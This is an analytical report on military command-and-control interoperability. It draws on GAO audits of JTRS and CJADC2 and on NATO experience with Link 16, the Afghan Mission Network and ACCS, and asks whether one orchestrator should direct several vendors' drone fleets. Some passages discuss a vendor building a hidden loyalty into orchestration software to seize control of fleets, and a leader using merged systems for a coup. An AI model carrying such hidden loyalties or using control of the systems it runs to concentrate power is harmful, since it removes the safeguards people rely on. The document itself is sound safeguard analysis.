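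Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they expect well-established safeguards that impose little burden to be harder to remove. On that view, whether a separation between systems lasts depends partly on how much it burdens the people using them. If a safeguard adds 30 seconds to every target report, commanders will ask to drop it.

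On definitions, Kamien makes the strongest case for erosion. US law now requires major defense programs to use a modular open systems approach, in which engineers divide a system into parts joined by published interfaces so that a buyer can replace one part without replacing the rest. Kamien points out that this governs how the parts connect but not what their terms mean, so two platforms can satisfy every interface rule and still run on vendors' definitions that no program office owns. He argues that artificial intelligence adds to the problem, because a coding assistant that tidies up a program may mistakenly merge two thresholds that differ for doctrinal reasons.

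Still, vendors keep the definitions because of how the Pentagon writes contracts, which it could change. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 set up a department-wide working group on data ontology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Kamien calls the new framework nascent and says it has yet to reach the command platforms that most need it. So the claim describes current practice well, but it may not hold for long if the working group gets real authority.

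The erosion argument explains why information would merge, but not why orders would. Cheap hubs, crises and proprietary definitions push towards a shared picture, but in the three-fleet example a shared picture does not let anyone command all three. The pressure to merge orders comes from the need for one operator per drone, which the orchestrator program is meant to end.

The officials in charge of the Pentagon's drone effort want each regional commander to build "its own mix" of systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The Pacific and Europe could then end up with different products, which would work against a single point of control for the whole force. But inside each region, one orchestrator might still command every vendor's drones.

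### Unity of command and friendly fire

Unity of command, the principle that one commander directs all the forces working towards an objective, settles who is responsible. It does not require the commander's software to reach every weapon directly. Many officers would still invoke the principle to reject keeping the systems separate, because three fleets that nobody can direct together may attack the same target three times and leave another alone. But a president who can give orders to three fleet commanders has unity of command over all three fleets, even though he cannot move the fleets if the commanders refuse. A country that fears a coup may want exactly that limit, although going through the commanders takes time.

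Buying AI systems from three firms guards against a hidden loyalty built in by any one of them. Directing all three fleets through one program, an orchestrator, can remove that protection. Some company has to write the orchestrator, and a hidden loyalty in it would give that company control of all three fleets. This risk remains even though a commander who lawfully uses the orchestrator could have directed the same fleets through officers anyway.

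The best-supported objection is that leaving systems unconnected gets friendly troops killed. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was working almost alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, had no wider view of the airspace, and had not loaded one set of the codes coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. The British board of inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the jet as friendly. It also listed seven other contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the crew's training and a fault in the jet's own identification equipment.

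In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the data network that connects ships and jets, had "noticeably degraded" in the preceding weeks and suffered regular outages. Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the ship's commanding officer and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The U.S. Navy summary also cites a lack of joint training and cohesion in the carrier group. Poor connections therefore contributed to the loss but do not fully explain it.

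Both crews lacked information. A headquarters with the authority to stop a weapon but not to launch one might also have saved the aircraft by ordering "hold fire." Neither case shows a need for one program that can order every weapon to attack.

Shared information also helps against a coup, because the commanders of fleets B and C can oppose a subverted fleet A only if they can see what it is doing. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers' systems could monitor one another in high-stakes settings, as long as no developer is far ahead. Unconnected fleets would be harder to capture together but easier to surprise one at a time.

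### Sharing information without sharing authority

Engineers can enforce a read-only connection physically. A data diode is a device with a light source on one side and only a detector on the other, so data can cross in only one direction. Fleet A can publish its reports to the shared picture through a diode, and an intruder in the picture cannot use that path to reach Fleet A's drones. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send everything several times, and nobody on the far side can ask a question. Fleet A also has to receive the picture, and a malicious message could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. The cautious solution is to show the picture on an officer's screen and keep it out of the weapons' computers. Someone then has to retype each target, which restores the manual work the connection was meant to remove.

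Separate signing keys protect the orders. Each drone stores its commander's public key and can use it to check that an order was signed with the matching private key, which the commander keeps. Armed forces would have to distribute the keys, replace lost ones and decide what happens when a commander dies. Requiring several signatures may reduce reliability less than it seems to. If each officer can be reached 90 per cent of the time, a fleet that needs one particular officer's signature is usable 90 per cent of the time. A fleet that accepts any two signatures out of three is usable 97.2 per cent of the time, provided that the officers lose contact independently of one another. Requiring all three would cut this to 72.9 per cent.

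The delay is harder to avoid. The Patriot crew had a minute, which is too short to find a second officer, so any rule requiring one needs an exemption for self-defence. Whoever controls the definitions could then exploit the exemption by classifying their chosen target as an incoming missile. A leader who can dismiss commanders can also appoint new ones and have the keys handed over, although that takes time and other people will notice.

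Federated gateways allow more traffic. Each force runs its own gateway, which releases the data that the force's rules permit and accepts requests from other forces but not orders. If another force requests a strike on a launcher, for example, a local officer has to approve the request and sign the order with their own key. Each force has to write its rules, get its gateway through security approval and keep an officer available for every request. If all the forces buy their gateways from one company, that company becomes a single point of control.

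The Department of War's memo shows how a federated design can leave data where it is while centralising the decision to share it. The memo directs the services to keep "federated data catalogs" that list what they hold and how to reach it, but it also lets the chief digital and AI office order the release of any of that data to cleared users with a valid purpose.

If the government owned the interfaces, the vendor would no longer control how systems connect. The same memo directs program managers to demand interfaces that outside firms can connect to without the main contractor's help. Kamien wants the government to own the definitions too. A joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars would approve every change and keep a log so that it could reverse any of them. He would also have some classifications expire, so that staff would have to recheck a building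 marked as a military facility before anyone could strike it.

Turning official definitions into a form that software can use is slow work. The Joint Doctrine Ontology, a trial in the 2010s, attempted this, and its developers found it difficult because doctrine leaves room for human interpretation while software needs one exact meaning. Others want the government to own the orchestrator as well. Small Wars Journal summarised one such proposal, whose supporters object to each service building its own orchestration software. Government ownership would protect a country against a disloyal vendor, but it could make a disloyal head of government more dangerous by removing firms that might have refused to cooperate.

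Nuclear weapons are a long-standing precedent for separating possession of a weapon from authority to use it. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. Troops could guard, move and maintain these weapons, but could not arm them without a code from higher command. Minuteman missiles also divide control among people. Two officers in an underground control centre have to turn their keys together, and an immediate launch requires two officers in a second centre to do the same.

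These controls make launches less reliable, because in a war the code has to arrive over links that the enemy is trying to cut. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros so that it could never delay a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, the officers who ran the system in peacetime quietly removed a safeguard that a president had wanted.

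The locks on nuclear warheads restrain thieves, allies and subordinates, but not a president, who can order a launch alone. They would also need changes to work on drones, because a vendor that writes a drone's guidance software could write it to ignore the lock. A different company would have to build the lock as separate hardware that physically blocks the weapon. That hardware would be a small fraction of a warhead's price, but it could be a large fraction of the price of a drone cheap enough to lose by the thousand.

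## What audits of US joint command-and-control programs found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported for more than twenty years on the Pentagon's attempts to connect its forces. Its reports give actual spending and delays, whereas the calculation of links and adapters used invented figures. One of the programs, the Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS), has ended. It began in 1997, and its radio for ground vehicles was cancelled in 2011.

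### One radio for every service

The services owned many kinds of radio, built to different standards and fixed frequencies. The Pentagon wanted JTRS to replace them with one family of radios controlled mainly by software. Each type of transmission had its own software, called a waveform. By loading the right waveform, a soldier could make the same set work with an old Army radio, an old Air Force radio or a new high-speed data network. A four-channel set in a vehicle could run four waveforms at once, and a gateway could pass data between them.

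By 2006 the Pentagon expected to pay about $37 billion for hundreds of thousands of these radios, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). It had spent $1.5 billion on development by the end of fiscal 2005 without fielding an operational radio. The forces still needed radios, so the Pentagon put about $11 billion into other models between 1998 and 2006. It would have spent some of that anyway, including $1.3 billion on an older radio that troops urgently needed in Iraq and Afghanistan.

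GAO blamed immature technology, unstable requirements and aggressive schedules. All three were harder to fix because separate service-led offices developed the radios and key decisions needed consensus, so disputes over requirements and money dragged on. The program also grew from a replacement for old radios into a high-speed network, but nobody reset its cost and schedule to match. The National Security Agency's security certification became long and difficult because so many users would be on that network.

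In March 2006 the Pentagon cut the program back, limiting the first batch to 11 waveforms instead of 32 and 13 versions of the radio instead of 26. The original plan was for most waveforms to run on most versions, which could have required engineers to adapt and test up to 832 combinations. The smaller batch had at most 143. The new radios also could not yet pass data between waveforms internally, so the first batch might need separate gateway boxes. The Pentagon put a single office in charge and told contractors to place their waveform code in a shared repository. It planned to hold rights to that code so that no one contractor would control the software.

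The ground vehicle radio failed anyway. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for the end of 2011 lists $1.65 billion for development, 91 development sets and no production radios. The planned order had fallen from 86,209 radios to 10,293, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled the Army vehicle program that needed many of them. Spreading the same development cost over fewer radios pushed the price of each one past a legal limit and forced a review. In *Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS) Ground Mobile Radio (GMR)*, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported an essential failure every 125 hours on average, against a requirement of 466. The radio's range disappointed the test unit even with 100-foot towers, and the Army's own evaluators advised against fielding it.

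A reporter told Wyoming Public Media (2012) that spending on the ground radio and the main JTRS equipment was about $6 billion, and that some smaller handheld radios had survived. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2011) concluded that the Army would "still need to find foundational pieces" for its main network.

The radio's weight, heat and unreliability were partly ordinary engineering failures, so none of these sums reflects the cost of interoperability alone. But the calculation of links and adapters assumed that somebody would deliver the hub. The services waited more than a decade for JTRS to deliver a common product and bought separate ones in the meantime, so they paid for both.

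### CJADC2 after six years

The Pentagon originally wanted CJADC2 to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reports on the progress of CJADC2. Between December 2022 and April 2025, the auditors read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the Joint Staff, the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as space or transport.

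A senior Air Force official said that people now largely regard the original aim as unrealistic and unhelpful. According to GAO, full command and control of a contested battlefield requires linking hundreds of critical systems, far too many to connect pair by pair.

The Pentagon has had trouble saying what replaced that aim. In briefings between 2020 and 2024, it called CJADC2 a warfighting function, a capability, and "the art and science of decision-making", and said it was not a program with benchmarks for cost, schedule and performance. It requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025, but had no framework for deciding which investments belonged to CJADC2 or for measuring progress.

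A requirements document of October 2024 clarified the goal by listing 12 functions for the connected systems. Most concern information and planning, such as tracking targets or generating courses of action. Others concern orders. The systems should help manage authorities such as rules of engagement, and give direction to allied as well as American forces. CJADC2 would therefore do more than provide a shared, read-only picture, which would leave each fleet's chain of command intact. The document also asks for "mission-type orders", which tell subordinate commanders what to achieve but leave the method open, so there would still be officers between senior commanders and the weapons.

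Without a framework, the commands and services mostly built their own systems. Indo-Pacific Command has a Joint Fires Network for targeting, Northern Command has an AI decision tool, and Transportation Command has a logistics dashboard. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO warned that the Pentagon would reach its goal "much more slowly and inefficiently, if at all". The services' approach is understandable because each has its own missions and a limited budget, and a connection to another service's system may mostly help the other service.

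The Air Force's share of CJADC2, the Advanced Battle Management System, had similar trouble. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) explains that the F-22 and F-35 fighters could not share information, partly because each had its own communication system. Lockheed Martin was the main contractor for both aircraft, so buying from one company had not ensured that they could communicate. The Air Force planned to fit KC-46 tankers with a communications system to relay data between the fighters and ground command centres. It later dropped the F-22 from the first version, partly because it expected to rely less on that aircraft.

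GAO found in April 2020 that the Air Force had started the system without firm requirements, a plan to mature the technology, a cost estimate or an affordability analysis. GAO reported that by January 2023 the Air Force had only partly supplied the plan, the estimate and the affordability analysis, and had "not delivered any capabilities to date".

### Why the data does not move

Classification was among the largest causes of delay that officials described to GAO. The originator of a report marks it with a secrecy level, and each level may be restricted to certain networks. Further markings limit which foreign partners may see it. These markings are hard to change, even when everyone agrees that they are too strict. The services' authority to classify their data does not let them move it between levels, so a commander who needs a report may have to wait for somebody else to release it. CJADC2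 leaders told GAO that this problem was outside their remit, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on it.

Proprietary interfaces cause a different kind of delay. An application programming interface (API) is the standard way for one program to request data from another. If a contractor owns the API's design, the government may be unable to connect another firm's software, or update its own, without the contractor's help. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office told GAO that it was having success improving how CJADC2 vendors use these interfaces.

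The modular open systems approach should prevent this, but the law requires it only as far as practicable. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 programs that began after Congress passed the main law in 2016. Fourteen reported using the approach at least to some extent, but they may have overstated their use of it. In 2023, GAO found that more than half of the major programs using the approach reported no plan to check before production that their designs conformed.

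Open interfaces cost money early and save it later. Program managers tend to concentrate on the price and schedule of development, although operating and maintaining a system accounts for about 70 per cent of its lifetime cost. The savings from open interfaces may arrive long after the manager who paid for them has left the job. None of the 20 programs had formally analyzed these costs and benefits.

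The B-52 bomber's radar program is one of the few in these audits with a cost estimate for an open design. Its managers first planned an open design that would accept new technology to 2050 and beyond. After receiving orders to use an existing radar, they estimated that converting it to an open design would cost $40 million to $60 million and decided they could not afford it. Nobody calculated what the open design would have saved. The managers also feared delay, but test failures and other problems put the program ten months behind schedule anyway.

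Two missile programs that adapted the same Navy design made opposite choices about open interfaces. The Navy program decided against them for lack of money, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had done a business case. The Air Force team first proposed only repackaging the missile to fit inside an F-35, but the service's acquisition chief insisted on a modular design with interfaces that other firms could use. The team expects this to make development slower and more expensive and later upgrades much quicker and cheaper, but no upgrades have been made yet to test that.

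Some officials objected that a published interface may help an adversary find security weaknesses. An interface that lets a ministry replace one vendor's part with another's also gives an attacker the same entry point to study on every system that uses it.

Proprietary interfaces result at least partly from having several vendors, but other obstacles would remain even if one company built every command system. Classification markings would still prevent a secret report from leaving its network, the services would still have separate budgets, the intelligence agencies would still have their own data standards, and allies would still decide for themselves what to share. The auditors did not report how much of the delay each obstacle causes, so their findings cannot show how much a second or third AI vendor would add.

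### Experiments and the pull towards one supplier

The best results in the 2025 audit come from the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The chief digital and AI office runs these about every three months, using live data on operational networks, and had completed twelve by the time of the audit. Each builds on the one before. US Central Command told GAO that methods from one event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The office also connected an operations planning system to a logistics system, so planners could immediately see supply problems in a proposed course of action. Previously, they had combined documents and slides from two staffs.

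In February 2024, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) traced it to these experiments. This is consistent with GAO's finding that no framework existed, since a few commands can have useful tools even if nobody can measure the whole effort. The tenfold gain is harder to assess because the command that benefited reported it, and the figure counts targets without showing how many were correctly identified.

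The 18th Airborne Corps ran its own series of experiments on the same three-month cycle. It reported 62 software updates in ten months of a recent deployment and credited them with a 600 per cent improvement in software efficiency. Its targeting team processed 55 targets a day, and officials forecast that AI could raise this to 5,000.

Keeping separate products connected is expensive when they are updated that often. If a system with direct links to seven others changed 62 times, and every change could affect its links, engineers would have to run 434 link tests in ten months. A single supplier can do much of that work inside its own product, without waiting for other companies.

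Officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared becoming locked in to certain vendors, because the chief digital and AI office was using one contractor's AI software suite in its experiments. GAO had previously found that such dependence can raise the price of software licences significantly. Lock-in would probably build up gradually, because each round of experiments connects more data feeds to the suite and trains more officers on it. A competitor would have to rebuild those connections and retrain those officers before it could show an advantage. An army that started with several suppliers could end up with one after a series of successful experiments, without anyone deciding to drop the others.

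In May 2024, the Pentagon announced a partial remedy called Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories). The department provides infrastructure that can take on new products quickly, licenses applications from companies, and uses a new buying process to test prototypes and expand the ones that work. This could make applications easier to replace, but the shared infrastructure could still be a single point of control.

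In 2023 the same office began work on a data integration layer for the department. After a change of leadership, officials told GAO that there would be no single repository or integration layer of any kind across the Pentagon, and that they would connect data where it already was. This is probably the most reassuring statement in the audit for anyone worried about one hub controlling everything. But it describes the plan in April 2025, and a year later the Army chose a common data layer for its test divisions.

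### What the Pentagon has done since

GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework to guide CJADC2 investments, share the lessons of its experiments and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first, replying that its existing process for managing groups of programs could guide those investments once it matured. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, with no action recorded.

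*Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an April article in the military magazine The Watch, describes CJADC2 as having moved in 2025 from experimentation to developing operational capability, but its evidence is mostly exercises and company announcements. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found no estimate of the lifetime cost of the Army's new command system, the same gap as in earlier programs.

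By August 2026, GAO had closed three of its 14 recommendations on open systems, all three about written guidance. The recommendation most relevant to interoperability costs was to develop a method that program offices could use to weigh the costs and benefits of an open design. In June 2026 a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department was not currently pursuing one and was concentrating on getting programs to put open design at the centre of their contract solicitations. This may well produce more open systems, but the Pentagon will go on buying interoperability without knowing what it costs or saves.

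In February 2026, GAO also asked Congress to have the Pentagon's chief technology officer review and certify the services' research budgets, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The technology chief's office supported the proposal, but the Army, Navy and Air Force departments said it would "restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree".

### Separation as a defect

GAO judges a program by whether it has firm requirements, a cost estimate, a schedule and measurable goals. These standards are good for exposing waste, which is why JTRS is so well documented. But under them, auditors count separate systems only as a cost. When several commands build different tools for sharing data, the auditors record duplication and isolation. They never ask whether the differences would make it harder for one person or company to control all the systems, and no Pentagon goal for CJADC2 gives them a reason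 to. A plan that put every command on one vendor's data layer could do better in such an audit than a plan that used three vendors' data layers.

GAO comes closest to valuing separation in its concern about vendor lock, but there it values a second supplier for lower prices and faster upgrades. Two suppliers competing for the same contract every five years would satisfy that concern, even if only one were in use at a time.

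The separations between systems that these audits found would be a poor safeguard against a coup. They are unintended results of budgeting and secrecy. They mostly keep information apart and do little to divide authority over weapons. Different commands may also run the same company's software. The separations create extra work, since analysts still retype data from one system into another.

Congress could make auditors count the benefit of separation by making it a legal requirement, for example that no single vendor's failure or disloyalty may disable or redirect more than a stated share of the force. GAO could then check whether the Pentagon had met the requirement and what it had paid.

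## What NATO's standards cost and which national controls they left in place

NATO cannot put all its members' armed forces on one data layer, as the US Army did with its two test divisions, because the members answer to different parliaments and buy from different companies. It therefore connects them mainly through standardization agreements, known as STANAGs. Specialists from the member countries draft a text, and each government decides whether to ratify it, sometimes with reservations. A country that ratifies then has to write the standard into its own regulations and contracts, pay for the equipment, and test its products against the text and then against other countries' products. NATO can press a slow member but cannot force it.

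### Link 16

Link 16 is an encrypted, jam-resistant radio network that aircraft, ships and ground stations use to exchange positions and targets. Its terminals take turns transmitting, each in its own time slots lasting a fraction of a second, so the network has no central station for an enemy to destroy. NATO's *STANAG 5516* (2006) defines the messages in numbered families. Some messages report the sender's own position and identity, and others describe aircraft that its radar has found. Controllers can also send orders to a fighter, and the pilot replies that they will or cannot comply. Every field has one agreed meaning, which guards against the kind of unnoticed change in meaning that spoiled the "capacity" figure in the factory example.

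Countries still implement the standard differently. Shephard Media's *Widespread use, but Link 16 integration challenges remain* reports that use of the link varies across the alliance, partly because some nations use fewer of its functions. Two aircraft can exchange only the messages that both can handle. Testers look for mismatches by trying systems in pairs, which takes time to arrange. In one US programme for allies in the Pacific, the test office announced its test windows about 18 months ahead and normally accepted only systems that had already passed a check against the standard.

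*Multifunctional Information Distribution System (MIDS) Program Case Study* (Gonzales, Norton and Hura, 2000), a report for the research organisation RAND, traces what it cost to put Link 16 on fighters. The United States had been developing terminals since the 1970s, but the first filled several cabinets and fitted only large aircraft. In the 1990s it developed a small terminal with France, Germany, Italy and Spain for about $650 million, of which the European partners paid 59 per cent.

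A version of the terminal made only for the F-15 needed 24,000 lines of code to connect it to the aircraft. The version for 14 kinds of aircraft and ground system needed 340,000, about 14 times as many. Both used the same core software of 97,000 lines. The connecting code therefore grew in proportion to the number of systems, as the calculation for a hub predicts, while the partners paid for the core only once. Separate core and connecting software for each of the 14 systems would have totalled about 1.7 million lines instead of 437,000. But because the systems shared software, a change to one aircraft's electronics could mean changing code that the other 13 also ran.

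Delay was a bigger problem for the partnership than expense. By April 1999 only 19 of 33 planned development terminals were available, and the US Air Force's F-16 team had one of the 14 it needed. Its first squadron with Link 16 was expected to be ready almost three years late. Shortages of parts from foreign suppliers caused some of the delay, as did the Air Force's own late decision to add the F-16.

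The Air Force was developing a simpler terminal for its F-15s, on a bid of $109,000 each. A 1991 agreement among the partners restricted members from developing competing systems, and in 1995 the Office of the Secretary of Defense told the Air Force to cancel its terminal and join the multinational programme. The shared design cost $160,000 to $183,000 per terminal, or at most $20 million extra for 257 of them, and was due about 22 months later than the Air Force's own. The extra cost may have been close to nothing, because a similar terminal for the Sea Harrier jet cost about $170,000. Gonzales and colleagues considered the delay more important than the money. They also doubted that the allies would simply have bought an American terminal, since some might have built less compatible ones or gone without.

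Link 16 left each air force under its own commanders, but it concentrated the design of the equipment. The US Navy's MIDS Program Office (2025) supplies terminals to 58 nations and to NATO. A flaw or hidden function in the shared core software could reach many air forces at once. The partner governments kept one protection by owning the technical documents, which they can give to other manufacturers. A second manufacturer using those documents would make the supply more secure, but it might copy the flaw.

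### The Afghanistan Mission Network

A data link carries short messages with fixed fields. Headquarters also need to share plans, photographs and intelligence reports, which the coalition in Afghanistan found much harder. In 2008 its members used four main secret networks. The United States had one for its own forces and another for its counterterrorism partners, while NATO had one for the mission and one for the alliance as a whole.

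Staff often relied on a guard, software that checks each item against release rules before it crosses, to send a report from one network to another. Guards worked when the data had a fixed structure, but they could not properly filter Word files and PDFs, which officers commonly used to share information. Phipps, who worked on testing the coalition's systems, wrote in slides from 2012 that this resulted in poor exchange of plans and intelligence and greater risk to life.

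RAND's *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (2014) describes how the coalition in Afghanistan moved to a common network. At a 2008 conference in Qatar, participants proposed moving American users to a network at the same security level as NATO's, so that data would no longer have to pass through guards between American and NATO networks. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in 2009, required every country to share its data on the common network. It began operating in 2010, seven years after NATO took over the mission. By 2011, 48 countries were using it.

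NATO ran the core of the coalition network in Afghanistan, and countries attached their own extensions, such as Britain's OVERTASK and Italy's CAESAR. Federal News Network's *Afghanistan coalition network paves way for future contingency operations* (2011) reports that the design let members share information without major changes to their national networks. Route Fifty's *Battlefield network connects allied forces in Afghanistan* (2010) goes further and describes the allies as subsuming their own secret networks in a common one. Both accounts can be true, because the common network became the main one for the war while each country still had its own network outside it.

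The network started with chat, email, telephone, web pages and video calls. Engineers then organised the data around eight "mission threads", each covering one military task from beginning to end, such as medical evacuation or fire support. Testers could then check not only whether two systems could exchange a message, but whether a helicopter request entered in one country's software reached another country's crew with everything the crew needed.

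A US-led test organisation reviewed every upgrade before it went onto the network, using laboratories outside Afghanistan so that staff there could focus on the war. RAND concluded that any coalition network would need such testing throughout its life, and found that sharing had required looser security rules. This partly supports the argument that exceptions disappear under pressure, since a war and a commander's order removed barriers between networks that had stood for years. But the study gives no figures for money spent or lives saved, and it relies largely on documents and interviews from the people who built and ran the network.

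### Numbered releases

To avoid repeating those years of improvisation in the next war, NATO allies now agree on standards in peacetime and assemble a network from them when a mission begins. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls this Federated Mission Networking and says that it depends on "trust, willingness and commitment". An official quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network* called it unrealistic to build a network from scratch for every operation, if only because of the cost.

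The standards come in numbered releases, called spirals. A government taking part brings its national network up to a given release and tests it with the other participants' networks. Engineers from NATO and partner countries also meet each year at CWIX, an exercise centred on a NATO training base in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where they test their systems together and record which combinations fail. They can repair faults before a deployment, when a failed link takes working hours to fix but does not leave a unit without its reports.

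NATO's standards releases put the allies on a shared update schedule, which rival firms have little reason to keep. The schedule also slows the allies down. Members of a mission can rely only on functions that all of them have implemented, so the country with the oldest release sets the limit. This process is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's order to field new AI models within 30 days.

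### The Air Command and Control System

The alliance did much worse when it tried to give everyone the same product. NATO (1999) announced the first industry contract for an Air Command and Control System (ACCS), which would plan and direct air operations. Sixteen years later, *NATO signs initial contract for ACCS In-Service Support (ISS)* (2015), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, still described ACCS as a future replacement for NATO's and members' own systems from northern Norway to eastern Turkey.

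Early plans put the cost of NATO's Air Command and Control System (ACCS) at about $500 million, with the system entering service from 2009. Defense Daily later valued the contract at about $2.8 billion, though the two figures may cover different amounts of work. A NATO official told Stevenson (2011, *NATO outlines ACCS roadmap*) that Britain had frozen its part in about 2008 for political and economic reasons. Still, *ACCS Addendum 3 Achieves Final System Acceptance (FSA)*, published by the system's maker, ThalesRaytheonSystems, reports that a later version passed final acceptance and that France was preparing to use it as its national system.

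NATO's auditors found similar problems in many jointly funded projects. In *The Need to Reform Governance of the NATO Security Investment Programme* (2015), the International Board of Auditors for NATO reported that two-thirds of 156 selected projects had missed their milestones in 2014. The 21 projects it examined closely were on course to cost about a third more than planned, mainly because members had added work. Bouffard and Kim's *Challenges in performance auditing within the NATO context* uses ACCS as an example of the programme and attributes delays across the programme to outdated procedures and poor coordination among military, civilian and national officials. Neither source measures how much these problems delayed ACCS.

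Governments find it harder to agree on a shared product than on shared message formats, because adopting the product also means giving up their own way of running an air operations centre. Link 16 and Federated Mission Networking let a country keep its software and change only the connection. This probably helps explain their better record, but three programmes are too few to prove it, and Link 16 also ran years late.

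### What the states kept

A government that lends forces to NATO keeps what the alliance calls full command, which includes discipline, administration and the right to take the forces home. The NATO commander receives a narrower authority, usually operational control, to direct those forces in agreed missions, normally limited by task, time and place.

Governments add limits of their own, called caveats. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north, away from the heaviest fighting. In allied air campaigns, a national officer in the operations centre may hold a "red card", which lets them withdraw their country's aircraft from a particular strike. Because of these limits, a commander cannot move troops freely to where the fighting is worst, and countries without caveats take more of the casualties.

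Countries also decide what information to release. On the Afghan network, commanders pressed them to share far more than before, but joining did not let a NATO computer order a German battalion south. Members shared a great deal of information and still kept authority over their troops during a long war and under strong pressure from their largest ally. Their experience is evidence against the claim that connecting forces inevitably merges control of them.

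Unlike a fleet commander inside one country, the governments had no superior who could overrule their refusals. In June 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, ordered a British general, Mike Jackson, to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo before Russian reinforcements could land. Jackson refused, London supported him, and NATO did not block the runway. If both men had served the same government, Clark could have asked it to replace Jackson with someone who would obey.

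The Link 16 programme shows the same difference between allies and the armed services of a single country. Canada, Norway and Britain withdrew shortly before the 1991 agreement, and nobody could stop them. The US Air Force also wanted its own terminal and was as technically capable of building one as any ally, but it had to cancel the project when the Pentagon's civilian leadership, which had authority over it, told it to.

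A single country could copy NATO's technical arrangements quite cheaply. Each of its fleets could meet a published release of the standards and run its own network extension behind a federated gateway. The independence of NATO's members is harder to copy, because if three fleet commanders answer to one president, the president can order all three to open their gateways. The separation would last only if a law, a legislature or a court protected officers who refused, and a leader planning a coup could not quickly get around that protection. US state governors have limited independence of this kind because they command their National Guard units in peacetime, but a president can call those units into federal service.

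States give up more control when there is little time to act. NATO directs the interceptors that guard allied airspace in peacetime through its own chain of command, because an unidentified aircraft can cross a small country in minutes. National governments still decide whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The decisions to launch and to fire are thus separate even when time is short, though this is easier to arrange for a few jets on alert than for thousands of drones in a war.

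### Maven and the next air command system

In March 2025 the NCIA bought a version of Palantir's Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs NATO's military operations, about six months after first stating its requirements. Comparing that time with ACCS makes the newer method look better than it is, because Maven already existed and American forces were using it. National governments kept command of their troops, but officers from many countries may now form their view of a battle with one company's software. This gives the company or an intruder the power over data and definitions that comes with a shared layer.

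NATO is also starting again on air command. In July 2026 the alliance awarded contracts to Anduril, Palantir and the French company Athea, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026). Each company will install its product in NATO's own environment for tests against realistic missions, and the alliance will then choose one. Athea, a joint venture of Thales and Atos, built the data platform Artemis.IA for the French armed forces so that France would not have to rely on an American supplier. If Palantir wins, it will supply both the alliance's main command software and its air command platform. Choosing Athea would add a second company to the system, but air command would still have only one supplier.

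The NCIA describes the platform as built around open standards, which should make later parts easier to replace. The trial is a competition that ends with one supplier. It protects NATO against a bad product better than it protects the members against one that works against their interests, because the losing firms will have no systems in service to compare with the winner's.

### Replacing networks with labels

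American forces have found it hard to build a lasting version of what the coalition had in Afghanistan. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) examined the part of CJADC2 that deals with partners and found that the United States still shared classified information with allies over many separate networks, most of them bilateral. The CJADC2 strategy aims for every approved partner to be able to see and act on data from every other partner's command system.

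The Pentagon plans to protect each piece of data instead of each network. Every file would carry labels listing who may read it, and software would check the reader's identity against them at each request. An Air Force programme called SABRE is developing such a system for all the commands, meant to replace separate networks that cost money to maintain. The inspector general found that the programme had no clear definition of when it would be finished and that the Pentagon had no standard for the labels. Officials agreed to develop one in line with an allied publication on data-centric interoperability. In March 2025 they had also approved a common method for judging the security of such systems, after operational commands had started building them with methods of their own.

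The DoD Inspector General treats the separate networks as an obstacle, much as GAO treats separate tools. They are expensive and slow, and they keep one ally from seeing what another has sent. But a country that releases files through its own gateway decides what to release on its own equipment. With labels, that decision moves to the shared software that reads them. Anyone who could change the labels or controlled the logins could open every partner's files at once. The partners could reduce this danger by each holding the keys to their own data, so that changing a label would not be enough to unlock a file. That would preserve national control over release but bring back some of the work and delay that the labels are supposed to remove.

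### When the receiver is a machine

AI makes these old problems worse for allies, according to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 journal article. Some members can afford to develop military AI and others cannot, and all hesitate to share the sensitive data used to train it. Machines that shorten decisions from hours to minutes also leave governments less time to consult one another. Public opinion also differs. In a survey the article cites, 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. Both countries host large American forces, and their governments might forbid an ally to use such weapons from their territory.

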